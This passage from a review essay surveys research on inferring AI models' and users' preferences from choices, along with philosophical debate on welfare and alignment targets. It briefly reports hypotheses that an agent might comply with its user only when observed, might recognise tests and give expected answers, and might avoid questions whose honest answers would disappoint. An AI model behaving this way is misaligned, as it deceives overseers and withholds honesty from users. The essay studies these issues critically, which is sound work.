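If the recovered costs differ from the user's, she can state hers in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues did this with several sets of costs, then recovered the cost ratios again from the new decisions. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so moving a ratio from 1 to 2 covers half the distance to a target of 4.

The ratios usually moved towards the target but often missed it. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to come close (80–120% of the distance). With minimal reasoning it was the most likely to stop short, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot. For GPT-5, 12.5% of ratios moved in the wrong direction with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's ratios did so most often. A user who writes that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm can't assume the model will act on that ratio. All four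 models date from 2025, though, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

The recovered costs were still useful for predicting where instructions would help. For each model, the researchers calculated how much its decisions would improve, judged by the user's costs, if it adopted those costs and kept its beliefs. The predicted improvement correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement. The same calculation failed for beliefs. The predicted benefit of telling the model the true probabilities correlated at −0.26 with the actual benefit, because the probabilities also changed the costs the model acted on. When the researchers accounted for that change by using costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

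### An agent with two sets of preferences

Yamin and colleagues recover a single set of costs for each model and prompt, but an agent might follow its user on some occasions and not on others. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, describes such an agent as a mixture of two logit choosers. With probability α it chooses as the user would, and otherwise it follows preferences of its own. If we call e raised to an option's utility its weight, and write u for the user's weights and v for the agent's, the chance that the agent picks option x is

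P(x) = α·u(x)/Σu(y) + (1 − α)·v(x)/Σv(y),

where the sums run over everything on the menu. This is the Luce Alignment Model. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance and the similarity of u and v its alignment. A fully compliant agent and a fully aligned one make the same choices, but they carry different risks. If compliance slips a little, an agent that shares its user's preferences does no harm, while one with opposite preferences may do a lot.

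One of Suleymanov's numerical examples works well as a choice of flights. A traveller gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 to a direct flight, a flight with one stop and a flight with two. Her agent's own weights are 1, 2 and 3, and α is one half:

| | Direct | One stop | Two stops | Direct, if the two-stop flight sells out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 50% | 33% | 17% | 60% |
| Agent, by its own preferences | 17% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
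| Agent, choosing for her | 33% | 33% | 33% | 47% |

With all three flights on sale, the agent appears indifferent among them. If the two-stop flight sells out, the agent chooses the direct flight 7 times for every 8 times it chooses the one-stop. A single logit chooser would still choose the two equally often. The agent had been choosing the two-stop flight half the time when it followed its own preferences, but only a sixth of the time when it followed the traveller's. Removing that flight therefore gives the agent's own preferences more influence on the choice between the other two.

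An observer who sees both the traveller's and the agent's choices can calculate α from this change. She multiplies the agent's chance of picking the direct flight from the full menu by its chance of picking the one-stop flight from the short menu, then subtracts the same product with the flights exchanged:

1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45.

For a logit chooser, the answer would be zero. She then repeats the calculation with the agent's full menu and the traveller's short one, and again with the traveller's full menu and the agent's short one, and adds the results:

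(1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45.

Dividing 1/45 by 2/45 gives the correct compliance of one half. This works in general because, with the agent's choices written as a mixture, the numerator equals α(1 − α)K and the denominator equals (1 − α)K, so their ratio is α. Once the observer knows α, she can subtract the traveller's part of the mixture to find the agent's own preferences. On the short menu, the agent's own chance of choosing the direct flight is (7/15 − 1/2 × 3/5)/(1/2) = 1/3. The calculation fails if the agent's choices always match the traveller's, because the observer then can't tell compliance from alignment.

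### When only the agent's choices are visible

Once people delegate a decision completely, there may be no record of what they would have chosen. Suleymanov proves that the agent's choices alone are almost always enough to recover both the agent's preferences and theirs, provided there are at least four options and the odds of choosing one over another sometimes depend on which other options are available.

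In another of Suleymanov's examples, the observer fixes the weight of one option at 1 and looks for the weight of another by solving a cubic equation built from the agent's choices. The solutions are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Two of these are the true weights, one from each set of preferences. The agent follows one set three-quarters of the time if the weights are 2 and 0.8, or about 59% of the time if they are 2 and 1.34. The remaining pair, 0.8 and 1.34, would require a negative probability. When the observer repeats this for the other options, only the three-quarters split fits them all.

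But the data don't show which set belongs to the user. She may have one set and an agent that follows it three-quarters of the time, or the other set and an agent that follows it only a quarter of the time. The observer could resolve this by assuming that the agent mostly complies, or by asking the user one question about her preferences. Gupta's experiment, in which language models chose for invented customers, also suggests that a little direct information helps. A record of the agents' choices settled none of nine questions about which product improvement customers would value more, while a record of what each customer cared about most settled three.

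Suleymanov suggests comparing an agent's compliance in the laboratory with its compliance in ordinary use, because a sophisticated agent might defer to its user only when observed. This comparison would be valuable if the model is right, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test the model on any agent. Odds can also shift for reasons other than compliance. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio tests, a useless third option changed the odds between the other two, although the models had no user to follow. A laboratory tester can partly guard against mistaking such shifts for compliance, because the formula should give the same α for every pair of options whose odds change.

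Even a real second set of preferences may not be the agent's own. Ellis and Huang point out that an agent may be misaligned because its user can't fully state what she wants. If the traveller never mentioned layovers, the agent has to guess, and its guesses could look like a preference for two stops.

### When the agent misreads the menu

An agent can also share its user's preferences but choose badly because it misunderstands which options are available. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. The AI interprets economics broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

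In Kops and Tsakas's model, the AI replaces each menu with its own reading of it and picks its favourite option from that reading. It may overlook some options and include others that aren't on the menu. They assume only that adding options to a menu never removes any from the AI's reading. For example, the AI may be wrong about what counts as economics, but it also counts everything it considers economics as social science.

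We can learn something about an agent's preferences if we assume that any option it thinks fits a narrow request will also, in its view, fit a broader one. Suppose an agent recommends the Crown when a traveller asks for a hotel in the old town, and the Bell when she asks for one anywhere in the city. The agent thought the Crown was in the old town, so it must also have thought the Crown was in the city. Its second recommendation therefore shows that it prefers the Bell to the Crown. If both hotels are in the old town, these choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but the agent's preferences may still be stable, because it may not have realised that the Bell is in the old town.

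Kops and Tsakas prove that a stable ranking and a reading of this kind can explain an AI's choices if and only if such inferences never form a circle. For example, no ranking would fit if the agent also picked the Bell from the hotels near the station and the Crown from those near any public transport.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that the agent shares its user's preferences. An agent that treats every request as a request for the Bell will pass, and it will please a traveller who likes the Bell best. Its recommendations are consistent with any ranking of the hotels, including one that puts the Bell last.

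The observer can recover the full ranking if the AI's readings also never make one menu look like part of another when it isn't. She can then offer the options one at a time to find out what the AI takes each one for. But an AI that meets this condition might still mistake every hotel for a different one. Its choices would be orderly, but it would sometimes recommend a hotel that was not on the list.

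### Making models do what they choose

A model may also have preferences about the work itself, which could affect how it serves any user. *AI Revealed Preferences* tested 20 models from ten providers by offering each one two tasks at a time. The model chose a task and then had to start on it.

In one experiment, models chose between a batch of work and one twice as long, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors or crossword clues. Models were usually more likely to choose the short batch when the work was tedious, even when the creative work would have needed the same amount of text, so they were not merely keeping their answers short. The difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason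 before answering. Among the nine that answered without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers labelled the questions on 15 features and estimated how much each feature affected the choice with the others held constant. By these estimates, models would choose a question that could receive a very helpful answer over an otherwise similar one about three-quarters of the time. They would reject a question whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker about 86% of the time.

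The paper calls this avoidance "covert sycophancy", suggesting that a model that no longer flatters people may instead avoid having to disappoint them. This interpretation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Models supplied the labels and disagreed moderately about them, and the questions may have shared some other feature that the labels missed. A chatbot's user also asks one question at a time, so the model can't choose a more pleasant one instead. The tendency would matter more in an agent that decides which problems in a company's accounts to investigate first.

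Nearly every model's favourite questions were those designed to prompt what models write when they are free to write anything, which is mostly contemplative essays. The paper calls this a preference for leisure. But an AI wrote those questions and people wrote the rest. Models also preferred well-written questions, so style may explain part of the result.

More capable models made fewer circular choices among the questions, with a correlation of −0.67. This gives some support to Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with capability, though part of the trend comes from weaker models that tend to choose the option in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on professional tasks such as those of engineers or estate agents, the same exclusion left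 no clear trend. The paper's reason for keeping all the models is that choices that depend on position are incoherent too. Keeping them is reasonable for predicting what an agent will do, but it makes the trend weaker evidence that capable models have more settled preferences.

### What makes a model's choice consequential

*AI Revealed Preferences* treats these choices as revealed preferences because the model has to do the task it picks, much as experimenters give people's choices real consequences by carrying them out. For the professional tasks, the researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose. An earlier study asked models whether they would divert a runaway trolley if they controlled it. *AI Revealed Preferences* criticises that study and does not accept the answers as revealed preferences, because they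 had no effect on anything.

The analogy with people is incomplete, because a participant who agrees to convert 80 temperatures gives up part of her afternoon, but it is unclear whether a model gives up anything. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. It defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and for this it is enough that the choice determines what the model does next.

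Yamin and colleagues use the term more loosely. Their models' choices were also hypothetical, because no patient's treatment depended on the diagnoses. They call the preferences revealed because they inferred the costs from the models' decisions instead of asking for them. This method is useful for showing that models describe themselves badly, and other researchers have found similar gaps between what models say and what they do. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, a 2026 study found that different models state almost identical values but often act against them.

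Neither approach guarantees that a model will choose the same way when it is working for someone. It may recognise that it is being tested and give the answer it expects the tester to want. *AI Revealed Preferences* argues that this is less of a problem for its own experiments, because a choice between converting 40 temperatures and converting 80 has no obviously right answer.

### Whether measured preferences predict behaviour

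If a measured preference is more than a pattern of answers, it should help predict what the model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and at least 89% for every combination of model and topic. The researchers then tried to use the preferences to improve the models' work but, according to *AI Revealed Preferences*, found no reliable effect.

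People who prefer £100 to £10 will generally work harder for £100. There are several possible reasons why the language models did not behave this way. They may already have been doing their best, or may not have treated the incentive as real. Or the utility functions may describe how models answer questions about outcomes but have little to do with what the models will work towards.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. The researchers estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used the estimates to predict the outcomes of games in which the models' choices affected their own payoff, a partner's payoff and the environment. They looked only at the final round because, with no later moves to plan for, differences in foresight couldn't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions still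 differed from what happened, most consistently for the model's own payoff. The consequences for the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

A user would care most about an agent's own payoff if it were bargaining on her behalf, so a questionnaire would be a poor way to choose a negotiator. Yamin and colleagues had more success predicting how models would respond to a user's costs, but they estimated preferences from the same kind of medical decision they wanted to predict. A user would probably learn more about how an agent will negotiate by watching it negotiate.

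## Whether satisfying preferences is the right aim

Even if an observer recovered someone's preferences without error, showing that an AI system should satisfy them would take a further argument. Samuelson did not offer one. In his 1938 note he wrote that nothing in his theory of consumer behaviour touched on welfare economics, except by revealing that traditional theory had confused the two subjects. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* instead describes his goal as telling from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. That description fits how economists later used his method better than it fits the note.

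Suppose prices change and a shopper switches to a weekly basket that costs £11, although her old one would have cost only £10.50. She has revealed a preference for the new basket. An economist who concludes that she is better off must also assume that whatever she prefers is better for her, and no record of her purchases can test that assumption. Someone who builds an AI system to satisfy preferences needs either the same assumption or a moral one, that the system ought to bring about what people prefer whether or not it is good for them.

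### Choosing against one's own interest

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argued that economists use a single preference ranking for too many purposes. They use it to describe a person's choices, reflect her interests, represent her welfare and summarise her idea of what should be done. Sen wrote that someone who has no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool", a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

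*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) explains that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes her feel sick acts from sympathy. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel any worse off, but she tries to stop it because she thinks it is wrong, she acts from commitment. A choice made from sympathy can still be a guide to her own welfare, but she may act from commitment even when she knows it will leave her worse off.

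Sen illustrates the difference between acting from sympathy and acting from politeness with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has it. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure pleased him, he would have nothing to complain about. His annoyance suggests that he would have chosen it out of politeness, while still wanting the large one. An AI assistant that inferred his preferences from such choices would keep buying him small apples even though he wants large ones.

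Economists can reply that a person's goals may include other people's good, so that politeness is just another thing she wants. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, answers that people can also follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, however broad those goals are. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines a passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat who lowers the blind because her neighbour wants to play a computer game. She thinks the game is silly, but does not think it is up to her how he spends the flight. An economist could still write down a utility function that ranks a lowered blind above a raised one. That function would predict her choice, but an assistant that used it to book her next flight might put her in an aisle seat, even though she enjoys the sun.

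*Rational Fools* proposes adding structure to the theory so that a person can have several rankings, such as one by taste and another by what she thinks right, and a metaranking that orders those rankings. Someone who enjoys meat but wishes she preferred vegetables places her taste ranking below another. An observer who saw only what she ate would learn only the ranking she acts on.

### The last apple

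In 1993 Sen gave another example, in which a guest at dinner can take an apple from the fruit bowl or go without:

| What is in the bowl | What she does |
|---|---|
| Apple A | goes without |
| Apples A and B | takes apple A |

A person who likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one goes without when the bowl holds only apple A. When it holds two apples, she takes apple A, even though she could still have gone without. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but they aren't confused. They follow a simple rule in which she excludes whatever would be rude and then takes what she likes best from the rest.

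Suppose a dinner guest politely declines the last apple but would take one if another were left. An observer who knows about manners can make her choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" as different options. This is reasonable, but it depends on knowing why she declined, which her choices alone don't reveal. Her reason also affects what an AI assistant should do next. If the assistant concluded from the dinner that she prefers nothing to an apple, it would stop buying apples for her own kitchen, where nobody else wants the last one.

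A menu can also change a choice by giving the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, a woman would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She likes tea as much as before, but has learned something about her host from the offer of cocaine.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman gives preferences only one of Sen's four roles. He treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which takes into account everything the person considers relevant to the choice. The guest's overall preference is to leave the last apple, and her liking for apples is one consideration among several. On this account, a preference can't measure the person's own welfare, because it includes her manners, her principles and her concern for others. If Ana turns down a better job to look after her father, she prefers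 to stay but may still be worse off.

A preference is therefore at most evidence of what is good for someone. Fumagalli (2025) reports in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that Hausman and Michael McPherson hold that preferences are reliable indicators of welfare when people seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. Ana's choice doesn't meet the first condition, and a smoker who underestimates the risk of cancer doesn't meet the second. Hausman acknowledges that people often fail to meet both conditions at once.

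An assistant that followed this account would treat Ana's choices as evidence of what is good for her, and look for reasons to doubt that evidence. It would also need some idea of what welfare is. Hausman thinks it is enough to know that things like health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare. Fumagalli objects that such generalities don't help when theories of welfare conflict, for instance over whether someone is doing well if she is contented but has false beliefs about her marriage.

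### Defences of revealed and informed preference

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the older practice. In a 2008 essay they treat preferences as an index of choices, and on Fumagalli's reading they take people to be better off when they satisfy the preferences they actually have. They also argue that economists are not therapists and have no business improving people's goals. This approach works well for comparing institutions. For example, an economist can say that every family would choose the school it gets under one allocation system over the school it gets under another. But if "better off" only means "has what she would choose", then saying that something would make a person better off gives an AI system no reason to provide it beyond the fact that she would choose it.

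The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference as a way of describing choices. According to Fumagalli, she makes the behaviourist argument that it spares economists controversial claims about psychology. When she writes about welfare, though, she considers the more fundamental desires behind preferences. Suppose Ana wants a quiet holiday and prefers a hotel by the sea, not knowing that it is next to a motorway. Her preference is a mistake because the hotel won't give her the quiet she wants. So one can defend revealed preference as a tool for predicting demand without accepting it as a guide to what people should get.

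Fumagalli defends the view that satisfying preferences is what makes people better off, provided the preferences are informed. Take a diner with a nut allergy who orders a cake without knowing that it contains almonds. Her actual preference is for the cake. Her informed preference, which she would form with accurate information and some thought, is for the fruit salad. Her ideal preference is the one she would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. Fumagalli thinks the objections to actual and ideal preferences are serious, since people are often misinformed and nobody knows what a person with unlimited mental powers would want. Informed preferences need only meet reasonable standards of information and consistency, which can be stricter for some decisions than for others.

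He answers five objections. He responds to Infante and colleagues' objection about the inner rational agent by saying that his standards apply to the preferences, whatever psychological process produced them. He responds to the complaint that nobody can reconstruct informed preferences by saying that economists have evidence besides choices. For example, they can use eye-tracking to see whether someone looked at every option, and factual questions to check that she understood them. If the amount she would pay for a mug still varies with the wording of the question, they can settle for a range, such as £4 to £6.

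He also rejects the complaint that "preference" has too many meanings, because different meanings can suit different purposes. He rejects the proposal to replace preferences with desires as well, because people's fundamental desires may be too vague to settle a case.

The remaining objection is that a thing is not good for someone just because she prefers it, however well informed she is. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger on a train and hoping she recovers. Years later she does, but he never hears of it. Her recovery satisfies his informed preference, but it is hard to believe that it makes his life better. Fumagalli replies that most cases are less contested than this, and that every theory of welfare has contested cases.

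That is a good reason to rely on informed preferences in ordinary life, but a weaker reason to think that they constitute welfare. Fumagalli also argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to increase people's welfare. Checking this would require a measure of welfare other than the preferences themselves, and someone who regards preferences only as evidence of welfare could make the same argument. On either view, an AI assistant in a restaurant should tell the diner about the almonds.

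### What an AI system could aim at

The philosopher Iason Gabriel set out the main candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Suppose Ben asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to the city where his sister is getting married:

| Target | The assistant does what | Ben might get |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ben tells it to do | the cheapest flight, which lands after the ceremony |
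| Intentions | Ben means it to do | the cheapest flight that arrives in time |
| Revealed preferences | Ben's behaviour suggests he prefers | extra legroom, because he has always paid for it |
| Informed preferences | Ben would want if he were informed and rational | a direct flight, because the connection is often late |
| Interests | is best for Ben | a flight the day before, so that he can sleep |
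| Values | it morally ought to do, as Ben or his society defines it | a train, if they think short flights are wrong |

Moving down the list protects Ben from more of his own mistakes, but the assistant needs to know more about him and make more judgements on his behalf. An assistant that wrongly follows an instruction is at least easy to correct. If it books an earlier flight because it has decided he needs more sleep, he may reasonably question its right to do so.

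Gabriel argues that aligning AI with people's revealed preferences is not enough. People sometimes prefer things that harm themselves or others, and people who have always been deprived may have learned to want less. He favours aligning AI with moral values instead. Because people disagree about morality, he thinks the task is to find principles for AI that they could still accept as fair.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues for three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. By preferences he means everything a person might care about, however far in the future, including other people and moral causes. This definition is closer to Hausman's total evaluations than to a list of purchases. Making preferences the objective lets Russell avoid giving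 machines values of their own or choosing one correct set of values for everybody. A machine that serves a vegetarian and a butcher would learn what each wants without having to decide who is right.

Russell's broad definition of preferences also answers part of Sen's criticism, since it can include commitments. The difficulty is then with his third principle, that machines learn about preferences from behaviour. The boy's politeness and the guest's manners are among their preferences in Russell's sense, but a machine has to distinguish them from a taste for small apples or an empty plate, and behaviour alone may not be enough. Russell acknowledges this problem, as well as the problems of combining people's preferences and of dealing with preferences that change or are malicious.

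### Malicious preferences

If an AI system satisfies preferences because people have them, a sadist's wish to see someone suffer counts too. Suppose three neighbours hate Ben. Write s for each person's own well-being, and suppose each neighbour's utility is her own s minus half of Ben's, while Ben cares only about himself. If the system adds up the four utilities, Ben's well-being enters the total with a coefficient of

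1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5,

so the system can raise the total by making Ben miserable.

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, wanted to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" (quoted in Fumagalli). In the example, this means excluding the neighbours' hatred and then counting everyone's well-being equally. Keeping the hatred but giving Ben's utility a weight of 2.5, which Harsanyi's theorem allows, would have the same effect.

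The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin saw a similar problem with kind preferences. If three friends each added half of Ben's well-being to their own utility, Ben's well-being would count 2.5 times in the total, while a friendless person's would count once. Dworkin therefore objected to counting any preference about how other people fare. Excluding these preferences may be fair when a government or an AI system adds up everyone's utilities, but it would be absurd for a personal assistant, which would have to ignore a mother's wish to buy shoes for her child.

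A system would also have to recognise malice. If Ben applies to build an extension, one neighbour may sign a petition against it because she would lose light, and another may sign because she hates him. Envy is even harder to handle. Most people care to some extent about how their income or house compares with other people's, so a system that ignored all such comparisons would misrepresent their preferences.

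Some philosophers object to excluding sadistic preferences because they distinguish what is good for a person from what is morally right. On their view, a sadist may be better off when his victim suffers, and the reason not to help him is that it would be wrong. Either way, an AI system that refuses to help him is applying a standard other than satisfying preferences.

### Four theses about preferences and AI

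Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist". They divide it into four theses and reject each of them:

- People act approximately as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
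- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

These claims are separate, so a developer could reject the first because people make systematic mistakes and still accept the third, as Russell does. Much of the case against the first two claims rests on biases, incomplete preferences and the limits of exploitation arguments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Someone may prefer one job applicant to another because she thinks he is kind or brave, and stop preferring him if she learns that he isn't. Representing her preference with a single number for each applicant omits her reason for it.

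They accept that a reward function can be good enough for a narrow task, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people are usually willing to trade off quality against cost or comfort against time. It is less adequate when a system acts across many parts of someone's life, because the person's preferences in one setting may not carry over to another, and may change.

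In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far researchers share these assumptions. They had two people answer the same questions about each of 94 papers on value alignment. Kappa, in the last column, measures how much more often the two readers agreed than they would have by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

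| Finding | Share of papers | Readers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| The paper uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| The paper never defines or describes values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |

The first two figures are less surprising given how the papers were chosen. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers on human feedback and preference training, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that were widely cited and dealt seriously with values. Papers that cite the founding work on RLHF are likely to use preferences, and RLHF maximises a learned reward by design, as Smart and colleagues note. The figures therefore describe research related to RLHF better than they describe alignment research as a whole.

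The sampling affected the third figure less directly, but the readers agreed least about it. If two readers each marked a random 79% of the papers as lacking a definition, they would agree about 67% of the time, so the actual agreement of 75% is only a modest improvement. Kappa can understate agreement when most answers are the same, and a version that corrects for this gives 0.50 for the third question and about 0.7 for the others. Most of these papers probably do leave "values" undefined, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

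Smart and colleagues also argue that researchers who train models this way commit themselves to viewing human values as individual, static and measurable on one scale. This claim seems too strong. Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote one of the four starting papers, acknowledged that their method aligned a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the raters and researchers, and not with human values more broadly. A developer can also use the mathematics of utility to fit a model without believing that the mathematics describes what people care about.

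### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF mostly doesn't align models with anyone's preferences, even when its developers say it does. Raters usually judge things such as how well a reply follows the instructions or whether it is harmful. A rater who loves rude jokes can still mark down a rude reply to a customer, so her comparisons are evidence about a standard for good replies rather than about her own preferences.

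They propose making such standards the explicit aim. A system should meet the standards that suit its role, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. They suggest what this might involve:

- It stays uncertain about what the user wants, and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another.
- When she faces a hard choice, such as Ana's between Lisbon and Oslo, it helps her to understand the options without pretending to know which is better.
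- It respects the values behind her requests and lets them change through reflection or experience, but does not manipulate them.
- It respects other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of revenge, and might refuse to help.

The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but the standard determines how it uses that knowledge and what it does when preferences are missing, changing or malicious. A system that only matched preferences would have to find a preference between Lisbon and Oslo even if Ana had none, and would need a special exception to refuse an angry user.

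The answers are still vague. A good assistant "might" refuse, but the description doesn't specify how serious the harm has to be, or when helpful advice becomes manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly complain that Gabriel's target is too abstract to put into practice. Their own target is more concrete, because people already have some experience of good and bad assistants. But existing roles can carry bad expectations, such as that a good secretary covers up for her boss.

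### Who sets the standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate and agree on its standards. They object to a single AI that maximises humanity's combined preferences, partly because the calculation would be intractable and partly because no developer able to build one would have an incentive to serve everybody impartially. Instead, they imagine many systems, with different standards that the people concerned with each system could accept.

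Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that can write stories from copyrighted work. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy it, most say yes, and adding up the answers favours building it. But that question is only about the users' own enjoyment, and they might answer differently if asked what would be right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders could have a veto, because mutual respect requires taking their claim to their work seriously.

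Negotiating over standards still involves preferences, because which standards the parties would accept depends partly on what they want. Suppose writers and an AI company negotiate over a use of the writers' stories that would earn £10 million. If the company needs permission, neither side gets anything without a deal. In a standard model of bargaining, published by John Nash in 1950, the parties agree on the split that maximises the product of their gains. If the writers get x million, the product is x(10 − x), which is largest at x = 5, so each side gets £5 million. If the law instead lets the company use the stories for free, the company can earn the full £10 million without a deal, so the writers get nothing. Both sides want the same things in the two cases, but the outcome changes with whether the company needs the writers' permission.

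Bargaining power matters less in an approach based on reasons. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer as one justification for the veto, tests principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. A writer can object that the company is using her work without asking, and her objection is no weaker if she is poor or has no better offer. Preferences still matter, since a person has a reason to object to a principle that frustrates something she cares about. But the people applying the test have to decide which objections are reasonable, and they may disagree about that as much as they disagreed about what the system should do. Children and future generations can't take part in any negotiation, so someone else would have to raise their objections.
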